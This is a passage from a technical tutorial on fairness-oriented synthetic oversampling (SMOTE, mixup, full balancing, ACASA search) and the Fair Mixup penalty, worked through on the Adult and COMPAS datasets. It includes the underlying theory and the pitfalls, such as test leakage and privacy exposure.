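A new row falls outside the source cell when λ is above 0.5, because its label or group then rounds to the target's. This happens half the time for any α, because λ is drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric around 0.5.

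This halves the effect of filling a scarce cell. Adult has 1,769 high earners among 16,192 women, a base rate of 10.9%. Adding 1,000 high-earning women would raise women's base rate to 16.1%. Mixing high-earning women towards low-earning women instead adds about 500 rows to each cell, and the base rate reaches only 13.2%. Mixing them towards high-earning men adds about 500 high earners to each sex. Women's base rate then reaches 13.6%, but men's also rises, from 30.4% to 31.4%.

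With a separate λ for each row, about 470 to 530 of the 1,000 rows will usually stay in the source cell. When five rows share each λ, as in Navarro and colleagues' procedure, the range widens to about 430 to 570.

Fractional labels don't avoid the problem, because the 1,000 cross-class rows have labels that average 0.5 and so have the same total weight as 500 positives and 500 negatives.

Replacing any λ above 0.5 with 1 − λ keeps all 1,000 rounded rows in the source cell. At α = 1, they lie on average a quarter of the way to the target. They cover only the source's side of the boundary, but in Adult the 14,423 real low-earning women already cover the other side well.

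If the model never receives the protected column, rounding the group affects only the group counts, because the model trains on the same features and label whether the user files the row under women or men. Restricting λ still matters because it keeps the row's features closer to the women's.

### Categorical columns

The new row in the example is 70% manager and 30% salesperson. A logistic regression or a neural network can simply multiply these fractions by its weights. But a decision tree can use them to separate synthetic rows from real ones, which have only 0 or 1 in these columns. If most synthetic rows are positive, the tree can learn that a fractional occupation means high income. That rule improves accuracy on the training data but doesn't help classify real people. Rounding each category to the nearer parent's value prevents this. If λ is below 0.5, every category then comes from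 the source row, and only the numeric columns change.

Chawla and colleagues' 2002 paper also introduced SMOTE-NC, a version of SMOTE for tables with both numeric and categorical columns. It interpolates the numbers and gives each categorical column the most common value among the source row's nearest neighbours. This value is always a real category, but rare categories tend to disappear. If 20% of a cell has a yes-or-no trait and the five neighbours were a random sample of the cell, most of them would have the trait only about 6% of the time. Using the most common value is also risky when the neighbours come from another group. A synthetic row based on a high-earning woman, with neighbours from the cell of high-earning men, is likely to have "husband" as its relationship.

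Fair-SMOTE, Chakraborty and colleagues' within-cell method, has a separate rule for each type of column. It starts from a parent row and its two nearest neighbours:

- A text column takes its value from one of the three rows at random.
- A yes-or-no column does the same with probability 0.8 and otherwise keeps the parent's value.
- A numeric column changes with probability 0.8 and otherwise keeps the parent's value.

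The method's two parameters, both set to 0.8, come from a search technique called differential evolution. The usual step in that technique adds 0.8 times the difference between the two neighbours to the parent's value. For a parent aged 40 and neighbours aged 44 and 38, that gives 44.8, which is higher than all three ages.

Chakraborty and colleagues' pseudocode for Fair-SMOTE makes a new random choice for every column, which can break associations between columns. If the three rows differ in both marital status and relationship, there is only a one-in-three chance that the two values come from the same person. The other combinations could include a divorced "wife". However, Chakraborty and colleagues write that Fair-SMOTE changes all columns by the same amount, which would preserve the associations.

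Newer methods deal with this by moving related columns together. *A Closer Look on Memorization in Tabular Diffusion Model* (2025) tests TabCutMix, which builds a row by taking some columns whole from one real row and the rest from another with the same label. TabCutMixPlus first groups strongly related columns, then swaps each group as a unit, so marital status and relationship would probably stay together. Neither method produces in-between values.

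Another approach is to interpolate in a learned representation. An encoder network turns each row into a list of numbers, the method mixes two such lists, and a decoder turns the result back into a row. DeepSMOTE, developed for images, works this way. Manifold Mixup instead mixes inside a hidden layer of the classifier, so it produces no rows that a tree-based model could use. Intharah and colleagues found little independent evidence on learned generators for tables. An encoder also learns mostly from the large cells, so it may represent the scarce one poorly.

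### Why new rows are less varied than real ones

Averaging pulls values towards the middle. Suppose two parents are unrelated, and a column has variance V in the cell that both come from. For a fixed λ, the variance of the new value is

[(1 − λ)² + λ²] × V

When λ is uniform between 0 and 1 (α = 1), λ² and (1 − λ)² each average 1/3, so the new rows have 2/3 of the original variance. For other values of α, the fraction is (α + 1) / (2α + 1), which is 86% at α = 0.2 and 53% at α = 8.

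Nearest neighbours resemble each other, which reduces the loss. If the parents' values have correlation ρ, then with uniform λ the fraction that remains is

1 − (1 − ρ) / 3

At ρ = 0.9, the synthetic row keeps 97% of the variance. Mixing identical parents changes nothing, so no variance is lost. Blagus and Lusa (2013), in *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, proved the two-thirds result for independent parents. In their simulations, independence was a good approximation with very many columns, because even the nearest neighbour is then far away. With few columns, neighbours were positively correlated. Adult is in between, since one-hot coding turns its fourteen columns into about a hundred.

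Only the new rows lose variance. If 1,000 of them join Adult's 1,769 high-earning women, the cell keeps at least 88% of its variance with uniform λ. But the missing variety is at the edges, because a woman who earns a high income from very short hours has few neighbours like her, and most rows made from her will move towards the typical case. Blagus and Lusa point out that the smaller variance and the larger number of rows also make differences between cells look more statistically significant than they are. Tests for choosing columns should therefore use the real rows.

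Drawing one λ per row preserves the relationships between columns. *Exploiting Synthetically Generated Data with Semi-Supervised Learning for Small and Imbalanced Datasets* (2019) shows that, for normally distributed data, the synthetic rows spread in the same directions as the real ones, but less widely. Drawing a separate λ for each column, as in the original SMOTE pseudocode, also weakens the correlations between columns, to three quarters of their original size when the two parent rows are unrelated.

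A study of heart-rhythm data, *Supervised Machine Learning Based Noninvasive Prediction of Atrial Flutter Mechanism*, restores the variance by multiplying the step towards the neighbour by 3/2. This works for any correlation between the parents, as long as they have the same mean and variance. However, a third of the new rows land beyond the neighbour. That may be acceptable when both parents are in the same cell, but when the neighbour is in a different cell, it defeats the purpose of restricting λ.

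### Impossible rows

An education level of 12.8 is harmless, but some combinations of values could not describe a real person. Adult records education twice, as a category and as a number, so a new row can have a bachelor's degree and too few years of schooling for one. Mixing also causes problems in columns with a special value. Most people in Adult have capital gains of exactly zero, and mixing one of them with someone who gained $10,000 gives a modest gain that may be rare in the real data. Mueller, Gruber and Fok (2026), in *Cascaded Flow Matching for Heterogeneous Tabular Data with Mixed-Type Features*, treat such columns as a problem even for modern generators. Their model first determines whether a value is special, such as missing or zero, and then fills in an exact number if needed. The same order would work for interpolation, which would copy the zero or non-zero status from one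 parent and mix amounts only when both parents have non-zero values.

*In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data* (2026) trains a model to estimate how typical a row is, and blends random pairs of rows, with λ close to 0.5, to create examples that fall outside the real data. This suggests that oversampling with random pairs and a large α risks producing unrealistic rows. Blends of near neighbours at a small λ should be more realistic.

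The user can easily count impossible rows by listing rules that the real table almost always follows, such as "husbands are men", and checking how many new rows break them. A new row is also suspect if the nearest real row not used in the mixing has the opposite label.

### Copies of a few people

Interpolation can also fail by producing rows too close to the originals. *Theoretical Convergence of SMOTE-Generated Samples* (2026) proves that SMOTE rows approach the original distribution as the dataset grows, and do so faster when K is small. But *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (2024) shows that with the default K = 5 and plenty of data, new rows are very close to existing ones and add little. It recommends increasing K as the dataset grows.

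These results describe large samples, and a scarce cell may have the opposite problem. Five neighbours are 0.3% of Adult's high-earning women, but more than half of the other rows in a cell of ten. With ten rows and five neighbours each, new rows can lie on at most 50 lines, however many the user makes. One warning sign is that the model scores much better on the scarce cell's training rows than on held-out real ones. Counting the new rows made from each parent shows whose records dominate.

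The copying also exposes people's data if anyone publishes the enlarged table. Every SMOTE row lies on a straight line between two real ones, and *SMOTE and Mirrors* (Ganev, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that use this fact. The first looks for three rows on one line. The middle row must be synthetic, so removing every such middle row leaves only the real ones. This attack separated real from synthetic rows perfectly on eight datasets. The second attack needs only the synthetic rows. By finding points where at least three lines cross, it recovered 85% of the real minority records on average, with no false matches.

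The proofs assume that columns are continuous and that no three real rows lie on one line. Whole-number columns, like those in the Adult dataset, may break the second assumption, but they also make synthetic rows easier to spot, because mixing two rows can produce fractional values, such as an age of 37.4, that real rows don't contain. A common privacy check measures the distance from each synthetic row to its closest real row, and Ganev and colleagues found that it did not detect the leak at all.

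### Test rows that leak into training

The most damaging mistake is to make the synthetic rows before splitting off the test data. A test row can then be used to make a training row, which gives the model a near-copy of the test row and often its label too. If a fifth of the real rows go into the test set, about 36% of synthetic rows are made from at least one test row (1 − 0.8²).

The mistake is common. Intharah and colleagues read 110 published applications of SMOTE in full and found that 46 had resampled the whole dataset before splitting it. After adjusting for publication dates, they estimate the share at 37% of all applications. They also found eight studies that directly compared resampling before and after the split, and in all eight, resampling first inflated the results. In research on predicting premature birth, more than 20 studies had reported near-perfect scores that fell sharply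 once other researchers split the data first.

Synthetic rows in the test set pose a second danger for fairness work because they change the set's base rates. The classifier from the first section finds 70% of high earners of each sex and wrongly selects 10% of low earners. Its demographic parity gap is 11.7 points on real Adult rows, but zero on a test set with four equal cells, where both sexes have a base rate of 50%. Comparing the test set's cell shares with those of the raw table will reveal the problem, as will searching for ages that are not whole numbers.

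## Deciding how many rows to add

The simplest rule is full balancing: add rows until every cell is as large as the largest one. Fair-SMOTE follows it, and it needs no tuning. In the full Adult table, the largest cell is low-earning men. With the cell counts that Dablain and colleagues report, full balancing requires these additions:

| Cell | Real rows | Rows to add | New rows per real row |
|---|---|---|---|
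| Women, high income | 1,769 | 20,963 | 11.9 |
| Women, low income | 14,423 | 8,309 | 0.6 |
| Men, high income | 9,918 | 12,814 | 1.3 |
| Men, low income | 22,732 | 0 | 0 |

The enlarged table would have 90,928 rows, 46% of them synthetic. Among rows for high-earning women, the share would be 92%. It is almost the same in the cleaned version of Adult, where about 1,700 real rows for high-earning women would yield about 19,300 synthetic ones.

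Ma and colleagues give the most complete theory of when adding synthetic rows helps. It covers the equal opportunity gap but not demographic parity. It also assumes that each new row comes from within a single cell of group and class, so it doesn't apply to mixing across groups or classes.

### How unequal base rates move the boundary

The theory covers a single model for everybody, which uses a person's features but not their group. The model computes the log-odds of a positive label, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the label's probability, and predicts "yes" when the log-odds are at least 0, or equivalently when p is at least 50%.

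Suppose 22 people in the Adult dataset have nearly the same age, education and working hours. Ten are high earners, including four women, and 12 are low earners. The odds of high income are 10 to 12, so a good model predicts low income for all 22.

Adding only high-earning women can bring women's base rate up to men's. Across the whole table, the odds of high income are 0.436 for men and 0.123 for women, a ratio of 3.56. The table therefore needs 3.56 times as many high-earning women, which takes about 4,500 new rows. If the new rows are distributed like the real ones, the four high-earning women in the set of 22 people become about 14. The odds of high income in that set rise to roughly 20 to 12, and the prediction changes to high income. In another set of 22 people with the same incomes but no high-earning women, the odds and the prediction stay the same.

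Ma and colleagues prove the general version:

change in log-odds at x = log(1 + (OR − 1) × ω(x))

Here OR is the ratio of the two groups' odds (3.56), and ω(x) is the share of women among high earners with features x. In the example, ω(x) is 0.4 and the change is 0.70. The change is 0 where no high earners are women and 1.27 where all of them are. It is never negative, so matching the base rates can only add positive predictions. By the same formula, the original imbalance lowers scores most where high earners are mostly women.

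This alone doesn't produce a gap, because men with the same features get the same lower scores. The effect on the gap depends on whether women's share of the extra missed high earners differs from their share of all high earners, which is 15% in Adult. Suppose the imbalance causes the model to miss a further 10% of high earners, and 20% of these are women. The model then misses about another 230 of the 1,769 high-earning women (13.2%) and 940 of the 9,918 high-earning men (9.4%), so the equal opportunity gap widens by 3.8 points. If women were only 10% of those missed, the model would miss a larger share of the men, and matching the base rates would favour men.

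The theorem therefore requires three main conditions:

- Just below the threshold, the group with the lower base rate makes up a larger share of the positives than it does overall.
- Enough positives lie just below the threshold.
- After the base rates match, the other group's true positive rate is still at least as high, so the correction does not overshoot.

On Adult, "just below" means a predicted probability between 22% and 50%. A user can roughly check the first condition by testing whether women make up more than 15% of held-out high earners in that range. The theorem needs their share to exceed 15% at essentially every combination of features in the range, so an average above 15% doesn't prove that the condition holds.

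### How unequal group sizes move it

A small group can also have a lower true positive rate when the groups' base rates are equal. Suppose that at some combination of age, education and job, 65% of women but only 40% of men have high incomes. If the table has 20 such women and 100 such men, 44% of the 120 people are high earners, and the model predicts low income for all of them. With 100 of each, the share would be 52.5% and the model would predict high income.

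Adding women without changing their mix of labels raises the log-odds of a positive label wherever women are more likely to be positive than men with the same features, and lowers them wherever women are less likely to be. The theorem requires women to be more likely to be positive throughout the region just below the threshold. It also keeps the previous theorem's conditions on who falls in that region and how many. The equal opportunity gap is then at least a constant times the imbalance, measured as (larger group's share − 1/2).

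A low base rate works against this mechanism because, as Ma and colleagues point out, it tends to make members of the smaller group less likely to be positive than others with the same features. Women in Adult have a much lower base rate than men, so adding women without changing their base rate could easily lower their true positive rate. A user who adds rows to both of the women's cells in proportion, hoping to represent women better, may widen the gap.

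### What full balancing guarantees

Full balancing removes both imbalances and also makes the two labels equally common. To analyse it, Ma and colleagues split it into three steps: match the base rates, match the group sizes, then match the labels. Each step adds its own shift to the log-odds. The result has this form:

reduction in the equal opportunity gap ≥ K × (base-rate term + group-size term + label term) − C × √(error of the synthetic rows)

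K and C depend on the data, and K is large when the disadvantaged group is heavily overrepresented among the positives just below the threshold. If the first part exceeds the second, full balancing will certainly narrow the gap.

For Adult, the cell counts give the label term exactly, as log(22,732 / 9,918) = 0.83, while the base-rate term is only guaranteed to be above 0.33. The label term is the same for everyone, so once the other two steps are done, it has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 50% to about 30%. A good part of the effect of full balancing on Adult is therefore that the model predicts high income more readily for everyone, which doesn't require synthetic rows.

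Some of the theorem's conditions depend only on counts. The group with the higher base rate must have a base rate of at most 50%, and it must make up more than half of the negative rows. Adult meets both conditions, since men have a base rate of 30.4% and are 61% of low earners. Law School doesn't meet the first, because 92.1% of white students pass. Making "fail" the positive label doesn't help, because non-white students then have the higher base rate but make up only about 13% of the negative rows (2,400 of the 18,500 students who passed).

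Ma and colleagues also show that, on a population with four equal cells, the error rate of a model trained on fully balanced data is at most 2ε above the best possible. Here ε is the average error of the synthetic rows, weighted by how many rows each cell receives. They measure a cell's error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and synthetic distributions give to any event. On Adult, high-earning women have a weight of 23%, high-earning men 14% and low-earning women 9%. If the distance were 0.2 for high-earning women and 0.1 for the other two cells, ε would be about 0.07, and the model's error rate could be up to 14 percentage points above the best possible. There is no such guarantee for the real population, where a model trained on the original rows may be more accurate.

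SMOTE doesn't satisfy the condition on synthetic error. Its rows lie on a finite number of line segments, which have probability zero under a continuous distribution. The distance is therefore 1, its maximum, and the guarantees give no useful bound. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their SMOTE results as purely empirical. *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling* (Ahmad, Kalan and colleagues, 2025) proves error bounds for SMOTE, but for imbalanced labels, without considering groups.

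### Why a gap can remain

Full balancing changes the number of rows in each cell but not the distribution of features within it. If 80% of high-earning men and 65% of high-earning women have features that the balanced model marks positive, the gap is 15 points, and adding more similar rows won't remove it. Ma and colleagues prove that as the real table grows and the synthetic rows improve, the gap approaches that of an ideal balanced model, which need not be zero. The remaining uncertainty is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of real rows, so halving it takes about four times as many. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general.

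Demographic parity can even get worse, because full balancing usually adds false positives too. Take a model for Adult with invented but plausible rates:

| | Before balancing | After balancing |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, men and women | 65%, 55% | 85%, 83% |
| False positive rate, men and women | 8%, 2% | 25%, 10% |
| Equal opportunity gap | 10 points | 2 points |
| Demographic parity gap | 17.6 points | 25.3 points |

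The equal opportunity gap nearly disappears, but the demographic parity gap grows by almost 8 points, so anyone who cares about selection rates has to measure them separately.

### Weights in place of rows

Training minimises the average loss over all rows. If new rows had the same distribution as the real ones in their cell, adding 12 for every real row would have the same expected effect as counting each real row 13 times. Ma and colleagues therefore conclude that perfect augmentation and reweighting are equivalent with unlimited data.

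Weighting the real rows can reproduce full balancing on Adult. Each high-earning woman gets a weight of 6.90, each high-earning man 1.23, each low-earning woman 0.85 and each low-earning man 0.54. Each of these four groups then has a quarter of the total weight, and the total still equals the number of real rows. This method needs no generator and creates no synthetic rows with impossible combinations of values.

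Any advantage of synthetic rows must come from the limits of real data. New rows can fill sparse regions, and a generator trained on other data can add outside information. Interpolation adds no outside information, so it can only fill sparse regions. In *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?*, Ma, Lyu and Zhang (2026) separate the effect of changed class weights from the effect of errors in the new rows. They find that changing the class balance can correct a model's ranking of cases when the model has the wrong form for the data, such as a straight boundary where the true one is curved.

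Synthetic rows also help less than real ones. In *Synthetic Oversampling*, Nakada, Xu and colleagues (2024) added between 400 and 3,600 synthetic rows. The loss kept falling as they added more, but stayed above the loss from training on all the original data.

### Searching for the numbers with ACASA

Since full balancing needn't give the smallest gap, Ma and colleagues use the search mentioned earlier, which they call Accuracy-Constrained Adaptive Synthetic Augmentation (ACASA). It works as follows:

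1. Split the real training rows into folds, such as three, with the same cell proportions in each.
2. Start with no synthetic rows, and record the model's cross-validated error.
3. List the possible moves. Each one raises or lowers the number of synthetic rows in one cell by a set amount, such as 20% of the largest cell.
4. For each move, generate rows from the training folds only, train the model, and measure its equal opportunity gap and error on the real rows of the remaining fold. Repeat for every fold and average.
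5. Discard any move that raises the error by more than a set limit, compared with the model from step 2.
6. Make the remaining move with the smallest gap, provided that it improves the gap by more than a set minimum, and return to step 3.
7. If no move qualifies, try nearby combinations that change several cells at once. Stop if none of these qualifies either.
8. Generate the chosen numbers of rows from the full training data and train the final model.

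On Adult, a step of 20% is 4,546 rows. Adding a single step of high-earning women would raise women's base rate almost exactly to men's, with less than a quarter of the rows that full balancing adds to that cell. Comparing every candidate with the original model prevents small losses of accuracy from accumulating over many steps. The search can remove only the synthetic rows it added.

Ma and colleagues prove that the chosen row counts are close to the best possible within the error limit, if the cross-validated estimates are accurate and the gap changes smoothly as rows are added. But with 1,769 high-earning women, a cross-validated true positive rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the experiments accept improvements as small as 0.3 points. Comparing two candidates is less noisy because both use the same validation rows, but some accepted improvements may still be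 due to chance.

### The simulation

Ma and colleagues tested the search on simulated data with 15 numeric columns. Group A had 2,000 positive and 3,000 negative rows, and group B had 1,000 and 3,000. Full balancing thus added 1,000 positives to A and 2,000 to B. All models were logistic regressions with a threshold of 0.5. The comparison included ADASYN, a relative of SMOTE that makes more rows where the scarce class is hard to classify. These are averages over 200 runs:

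| Method | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy on four equal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.280 | 61.9% |
| Full balancing, reweighting | 0.236 | 73.5% |
| Full balancing, SMOTE | 0.214 | 75.6% |
| Full balancing, ADASYN | 0.206 | 75.8% |
| ACASA, reweighting | 0.167 | 73.1% |
| ACASA, SMOTE | 0.145 | 75.3% |
| ACASA, ADASYN | 0.153 | 75.2% |

Choosing the numbers well narrowed the gap more than making synthetic rows did. The search narrowed it by a further 0.069 with either reweighting or SMOTE, while replacing weights with SMOTE rows narrowed it by 0.022. Adaptive reweighting left a smaller gap than every form of full balancing, but was about 2 points less accurate than the synthetic versions.

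The accuracy figures favour any method that balances the training data, because the test set had 5,000 rows from each cell. Half of its rows were positive, compared with a third of the training rows. A user would not see SMOTE's accuracy gain of more than 13 points in a population with the original proportions. The equal opportunity gap doesn't have this problem, since each true positive rate is calculated from the positives of only one group.

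The search also weighted the four cells equally when averaging the error. Augmentation greatly improved accuracy by that measure, so a one-point limit on lost accuracy could hardly have restricted the search. If the search used ordinary accuracy on Adult, the same limit would probably stop it much earlier.

The data may also have favoured SMOTE over reweighting. In five of the columns, 12% of group B's positive rows came from a distribution about ten times as wide as that of the rest. Reweighting multiplies the influence of such outliers, while interpolation tends to place new rows closer to typical ones.

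In two further experiments, Ma and colleagues varied one imbalance at a time. First they cut group B's positives from 1,500 to 30 while keeping both groups at 3,000 rows. With ordinary training, the gap grew, then shrank when positives were scarcest because the model was by then missing positives in both groups. Full balancing kept the gap much smaller over most of the range. Then they cut group B from 3,000 rows to 60, keeping base rates equal. The gap generally grew, as the theory predicts, and SMOTE reduced it more than reweighting did. In both experiments, augmentation results became erratic when very few real rows were left.

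### The COMPAS study

The one real dataset in the study comes from COMPAS, software that US courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The label records whether the person reoffended within two years, and the groups are men and women. Le Quy and colleagues count 6,172 people after cleaning. Ma and colleagues used 49% of the rows for fitting, so each model trained on about 3,000 people. They predicted reoffending from age, prior offences, three counts of juvenile offences and whether the charge was a felony, and repeated the study with 100 random splits.

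Here, a positive prediction is bad for the person who receives it. Equal opportunity means the model flags the same share of male and female reoffenders, and raising women's true positive rate means flagging more women.

At a threshold of 0.5, full balancing narrowed the gap whether it used reweighting, SMOTE or a diffusion model (a neural generator that learns to turn random noise into realistic rows). ACASA narrowed it further with all three, mostly with its first move. SMOTE again did better than reweighting, and it did about as well as the diffusion model when the search limited the loss of accuracy.

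Ma and colleagues then used held-out calibration rows to choose separate thresholds for men and women. They looked for the most accurate pair that kept the gap below a set limit, trying limits from 0.05 upwards. After this adjustment, full balancing could do worse than training on the original data, while the ACASA models did better than both. They found the same pattern with the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between predictions and labels.

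A likely reason is that thresholds alone can achieve much of what balancing does. Once each group has its own threshold, a general rise in scores makes no difference, and only the model's ranking of people within each group matters. Full balancing can harm that ranking by giving a small cell and its synthetic rows a lot of influence. A user who plans to adjust thresholds anyway should therefore compare any augmented model with the original after adjusting the thresholds of both. The evidence for ACASA itself is still thin. It comes from one simulated design and one real table, and the search used different step sizes and limits for each.

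### When extra rows do harm

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Augmentation in Imbalanced Learning*, study the simpler case of one scarce label and no groups. They ask how far training on the enlarged table pulls a model away from the best model for equally common labels. To a first approximation, the pull is

(majority share − 1/2) × difference between the classes + synthetic share × error of the synthetic rows

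The "difference between the classes" is the difference in their effects on the model's parameters. At the best balanced model, these two effects cancel. In some problems each effect is zero by itself, so the first term is zero whatever the imbalance, and synthetic rows can only add error.

Ma and Zhang simulated such a case with 100 minority and 2,000 majority rows, in two clouds of the same shape on opposite sides of zero. SMOTE failed to improve the model, and adding more rows typically made it worse. The same happened with a generator that was given the true shape of the cloud and had to estimate only its centre. Only rows from the true distribution helped. The model had no intercept, the constant that moves all scores up or down together. A logistic regression with an intercept can't be in exactly this position, because positive rows always push the intercept up and negative rows push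 it down. For most tabular classifiers, the greater risk is adding the wrong number of rows.

Full balancing makes the first term zero but leaves the second. If the two terms act along the same line, a different number of rows can make them cancel. In one example, the majority is centred at 0, the minority at 1 and the synthetic rows at 0.5, because the generator places them too close to the majority. The right number of rows is then four times what full balancing adds. If the synthetic rows were centred at 0.75, the same formula would give 1.45 times. Cross-class mixing causes a similar displacement when the new rows keep the scarce label, though it also changes their spread. If the second term acts along a different line from the first, no number of rows can cancel it.

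A user can't observe these directions, so Ma and Zhang recommend trying several amounts and choosing the one with the lowest cross-validated loss, giving both labels equal weight. They tested this on 50,857 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, an intensive-care database, with four generators including SMOTE. Adding some synthetic rows was often better than adding none, but the best amount varied. With logistic regression, it was below, near or above full balancing, depending on the outcome and the generator. For predicting deaths with a support vector machine, it was often 40% to 60% of full balancing, or 16,000 to 24,000 synthetic rows instead of 39,000.

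## Using mixed rows as a penalty instead of as extra data

Fair Mixup adds no mixed rows to the training data, so there is no need to choose how many to add. The model learns its task from real rows only. Fair Mixup uses mixed rows to measure how much the model's average score changes along the path from one group to the other, and it penalizes that change during training. The mixed rows are never labeled, which avoids the risk of giving them wrong labels.

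### Gaps that close only on the training data

A simpler penalty compares the two groups directly. Training then minimises

loss + s × |average score in group 0 − average score in group 1|

where s sets the strength of the penalty. The part between the bars is the score gap. It uses scores because yes-or-no decisions jump from 0 to 1, and neural networks need a quantity that changes smoothly.

A flexible network can shrink this gap without becoming fairer to people outside the training data. For example, it might raise the scores of a few women in that data, which doesn't help other women. In Chuang and Mroueh's tests on the Adult dataset, the plain gap penalty did better than Fair Mixup on the training rows but worse on the test rows.

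Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied the problem on COMPAS, with 1,050 runs for each training set size. With the plain penalty, the score gap between men and women on test data was 5.6 points after training on 250 rows and 2.6 points after training on 2,500. Some fairness penalties doubled the difference between the training gap and the test gap, compared with ordinary training. A penalty can still make the test gap smaller than it would have been without one, but the training gap is a poor estimate of the test gap.

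### The path from one group to the other

The method uses the mixup formula to mix a random row x₀ from group 0 with a random row x₁ from group 1, so that the mixed row moves from x₀ to x₁ as λ goes from 0 to 1. The two rows don't have to be near neighbours, and for demographic parity their labels don't have to match, so a high-earning woman may be paired with a low-earning man. Adult has about 530 million possible pairs of one woman and one man.

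Now write m(λ) for the model's average score over all pairs at a given λ. At λ = 0 every mixed row is a real row from group 0, so m(0) is that group's average score. Likewise, m(1) is the average score of group 1. In between, m(λ) traces a curve, and Fair Mixup's penalty is the length of that curve:

penalty = ∫₀¹ |m′(λ)| dλ

Here m′(λ) is the slope of the curve. "Length" means the total distance the average score moves up and down, so a constant score has a length of 0.

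The penalty is never smaller than the score gap. Adding up all the small changes along the path gives the total change:

m(1) − m(0) = ∫₀¹ m′(λ) dλ

The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, so

score gap = |∫₀¹ m′(λ) dλ| ≤ ∫₀¹ |m′(λ)| dλ = penalty

Rises and falls in the curve cancel on the left side but add up on the right. The two sides are equal when the curve only rises or only falls.

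Suppose the average score is 0.3 for women, rises steadily to 0.5 halfway along the path, and falls steadily to 0.3 for men. The score gap between the groups is 0, so the plain penalty is also 0. The path penalty adds the rise and the fall, giving 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

Chuang and Mroueh reason that a model with such a curve is still sensitive to group differences, and that the curve's two ends may match only on the training rows. A flat curve is harder to produce by accident. Experiments support this intuition, but the inequality compares the gap and the penalty on the same data, and Chuang and Mroueh don't prove that a small penalty in training leads to a small gap on new rows.

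### A penalty on identical groups

The curve can also bend when the model treats both groups identically. Suppose men and women have the same mix of rows, and a logistic regression scores half of each group at 50% and the other half at 1.8%. Both groups average 25.9%. Logistic regression is linear in the log-odds, so a row halfway between one scored 50% and one scored 1.8% scores 11.9%, far below their average score. At λ = 0.5, the average over all pairs is 18.9%. The curve drops 7 points and climbs back, so the penalty is 0.14.

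The model can reduce this part of the penalty by making its scores less extreme. Fair Mixup therefore also acts as a general form of regularisation, discouraging complicated models. That may be part of why it carries over to new data, and it would fit Chuang and Mroueh's finding that Fair Mixup could improve average precision on Adult compared with training with no penalty.

### The formula with the gradient

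To train with the penalty, the software needs the slope m′(λ). The chain rule gives it as

m′(λ) = average over pairs of ∇f(mixed row) · (x₁ − x₀)

where f is the model's score and the gradient ∇f lists how fast the score changes with each column. Multiply each rate by the difference between the two people in that column, and add up. Suppose that at some mixed row the score rises by 0.01 per weekly hour and by 0.03 per level of education. If the man works 6 hours more than the woman and has one level less education, this pair contributes 6 × 0.01 − 1 × 0.03 = 0.03.

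Substituting the slope into the penalty gives the closed form:

penalty = ∫₀¹ |average over pairs of ∇f(mixed row) · (x₁ − x₀)| dλ

Fair Mixup averages over pairs before taking the absolute value, so a pair that contributes 0.03 can cancel one that contributes −0.03. The method therefore limits differences between groups but gives no guarantee about any particular pair of people.

For equalized odds, the method uses two paths, one for each label. On Adult, one path runs from high-earning women to high-earning men and the other from low-earning women to low-earning men. The penalty is the sum of the two lengths, which is at least the sum of the score gaps within the two labels, by the same argument as before. Keeping only the path between high earners would give a version for equal opportunity.

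### The training loop

One training step for demographic parity on Adult goes as follows:

1. Draw 500 rows at random from each group.
2. Compute the ordinary loss on these 1,000 real rows.
3. Pair each row from one group with a row from the other, and draw a single λ for the whole batch.
4. Mix every pair with that λ, and compute the gradient of the score at each mixed row.
5. Average the pairs' contributions to the slope, and take the absolute value.
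6. Multiply the result by s, add it to the loss, and update the model.

Each batch gets a new λ, so training covers the whole path over many batches. For equalized odds, step 1 draws 250 rows from each of the four cells, and steps 3 to 5 run once for each label. The user tries several values of s and compares the models on validation rows.

Chuang and Mroueh say they use one λ per batch because it works well and saves computation. Sharing λ also keeps rises in the score from cancelling falls. If every pair had its own λ, step 5 would average slopes from all along the path before taking the absolute value. In the example with scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, the penalty would then shrink from 0.4 to about 0, which is just the score gap. For making synthetic rows, however, a fresh λ for each row is better.

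Balancing the batches is useful in itself because it makes the measured gaps less noisy. A random batch of 1,000 Adult rows would contain only about 36 high-earning women, so their average score would be very noisy. If scores vary equally in every cell, drawing 250 rows from each cell halves the sampling error of the gap among high earners. It reduces the sampling error of the demographic parity gap by only about 6%, because women already make up a third of the table.

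Laakom and colleagues tested balanced batches with the plain gap penalty. The test gap between men and women fell from 2.6 points to 0.3 on COMPAS with 2,500 training rows, and from 3.8 to 2.0 on Adult with 20,000. So balancing could account for part of any improvement over an ordinary model. It probably doesn't explain Fair Mixup's advantage over the plain penalty, since Chuang and Mroueh describe the same sampling for all their models on Adult.

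In the equalized odds version, balancing also changes the ordinary loss because each cell makes up a quarter of every batch. This has the same average effect as the full-balancing weights from the previous section. Comparing the penalized model with one trained on the same batches without the penalty isolates the path penalty's effect.

### Why tree ensembles are out

Fair Mixup needs a model whose score changes smoothly with its inputs, such as a logistic regression or a neural network. A decision tree gives every row in a region the same score, and the score jumps only at the region's edge. The score's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the formula would return a penalty of 0 however large the gap between groups. This rules out random forests and boosted trees, which do work with the methods that add rows.

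Rounding a mixed occupation to "manager" would also add jumps to the path, and the gradient does not capture jumps. The mixed rows therefore have to keep values such as 70% manager, even though rounding helped earlier by preventing trees from using these fractional values to identify synthetic rows.

A user can still draw the curve for a random forest by scoring mixed rows at many values of λ and adding up the changes, but this only measures the model and can't be used to train it.

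### What the penalty does in a linear model

Chuang and Mroueh solve a simplified case exactly. The score is a weighted sum of fixed features, which may be columns or functions of columns. The loss rewards high scores for positive rows and low scores for negative ones. Both fairness penalties are squared, and a further penalty of strength r discourages large weights.

Let d be the difference in average features between positive and negative rows, and g the difference between the groups. With no fairness penalty, the best weights are d / r. The plain gap penalty changes them to

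weights = (1/r) × [d − g × (g · d) / (|g|² + r/s)]

The subtracted term is the part of d that points along g. As s grows, the model stops using that direction altogether but uses every direction perpendicular to g exactly as before.

Fair Mixup gives

weights = (s × D + r × I)⁻¹ d

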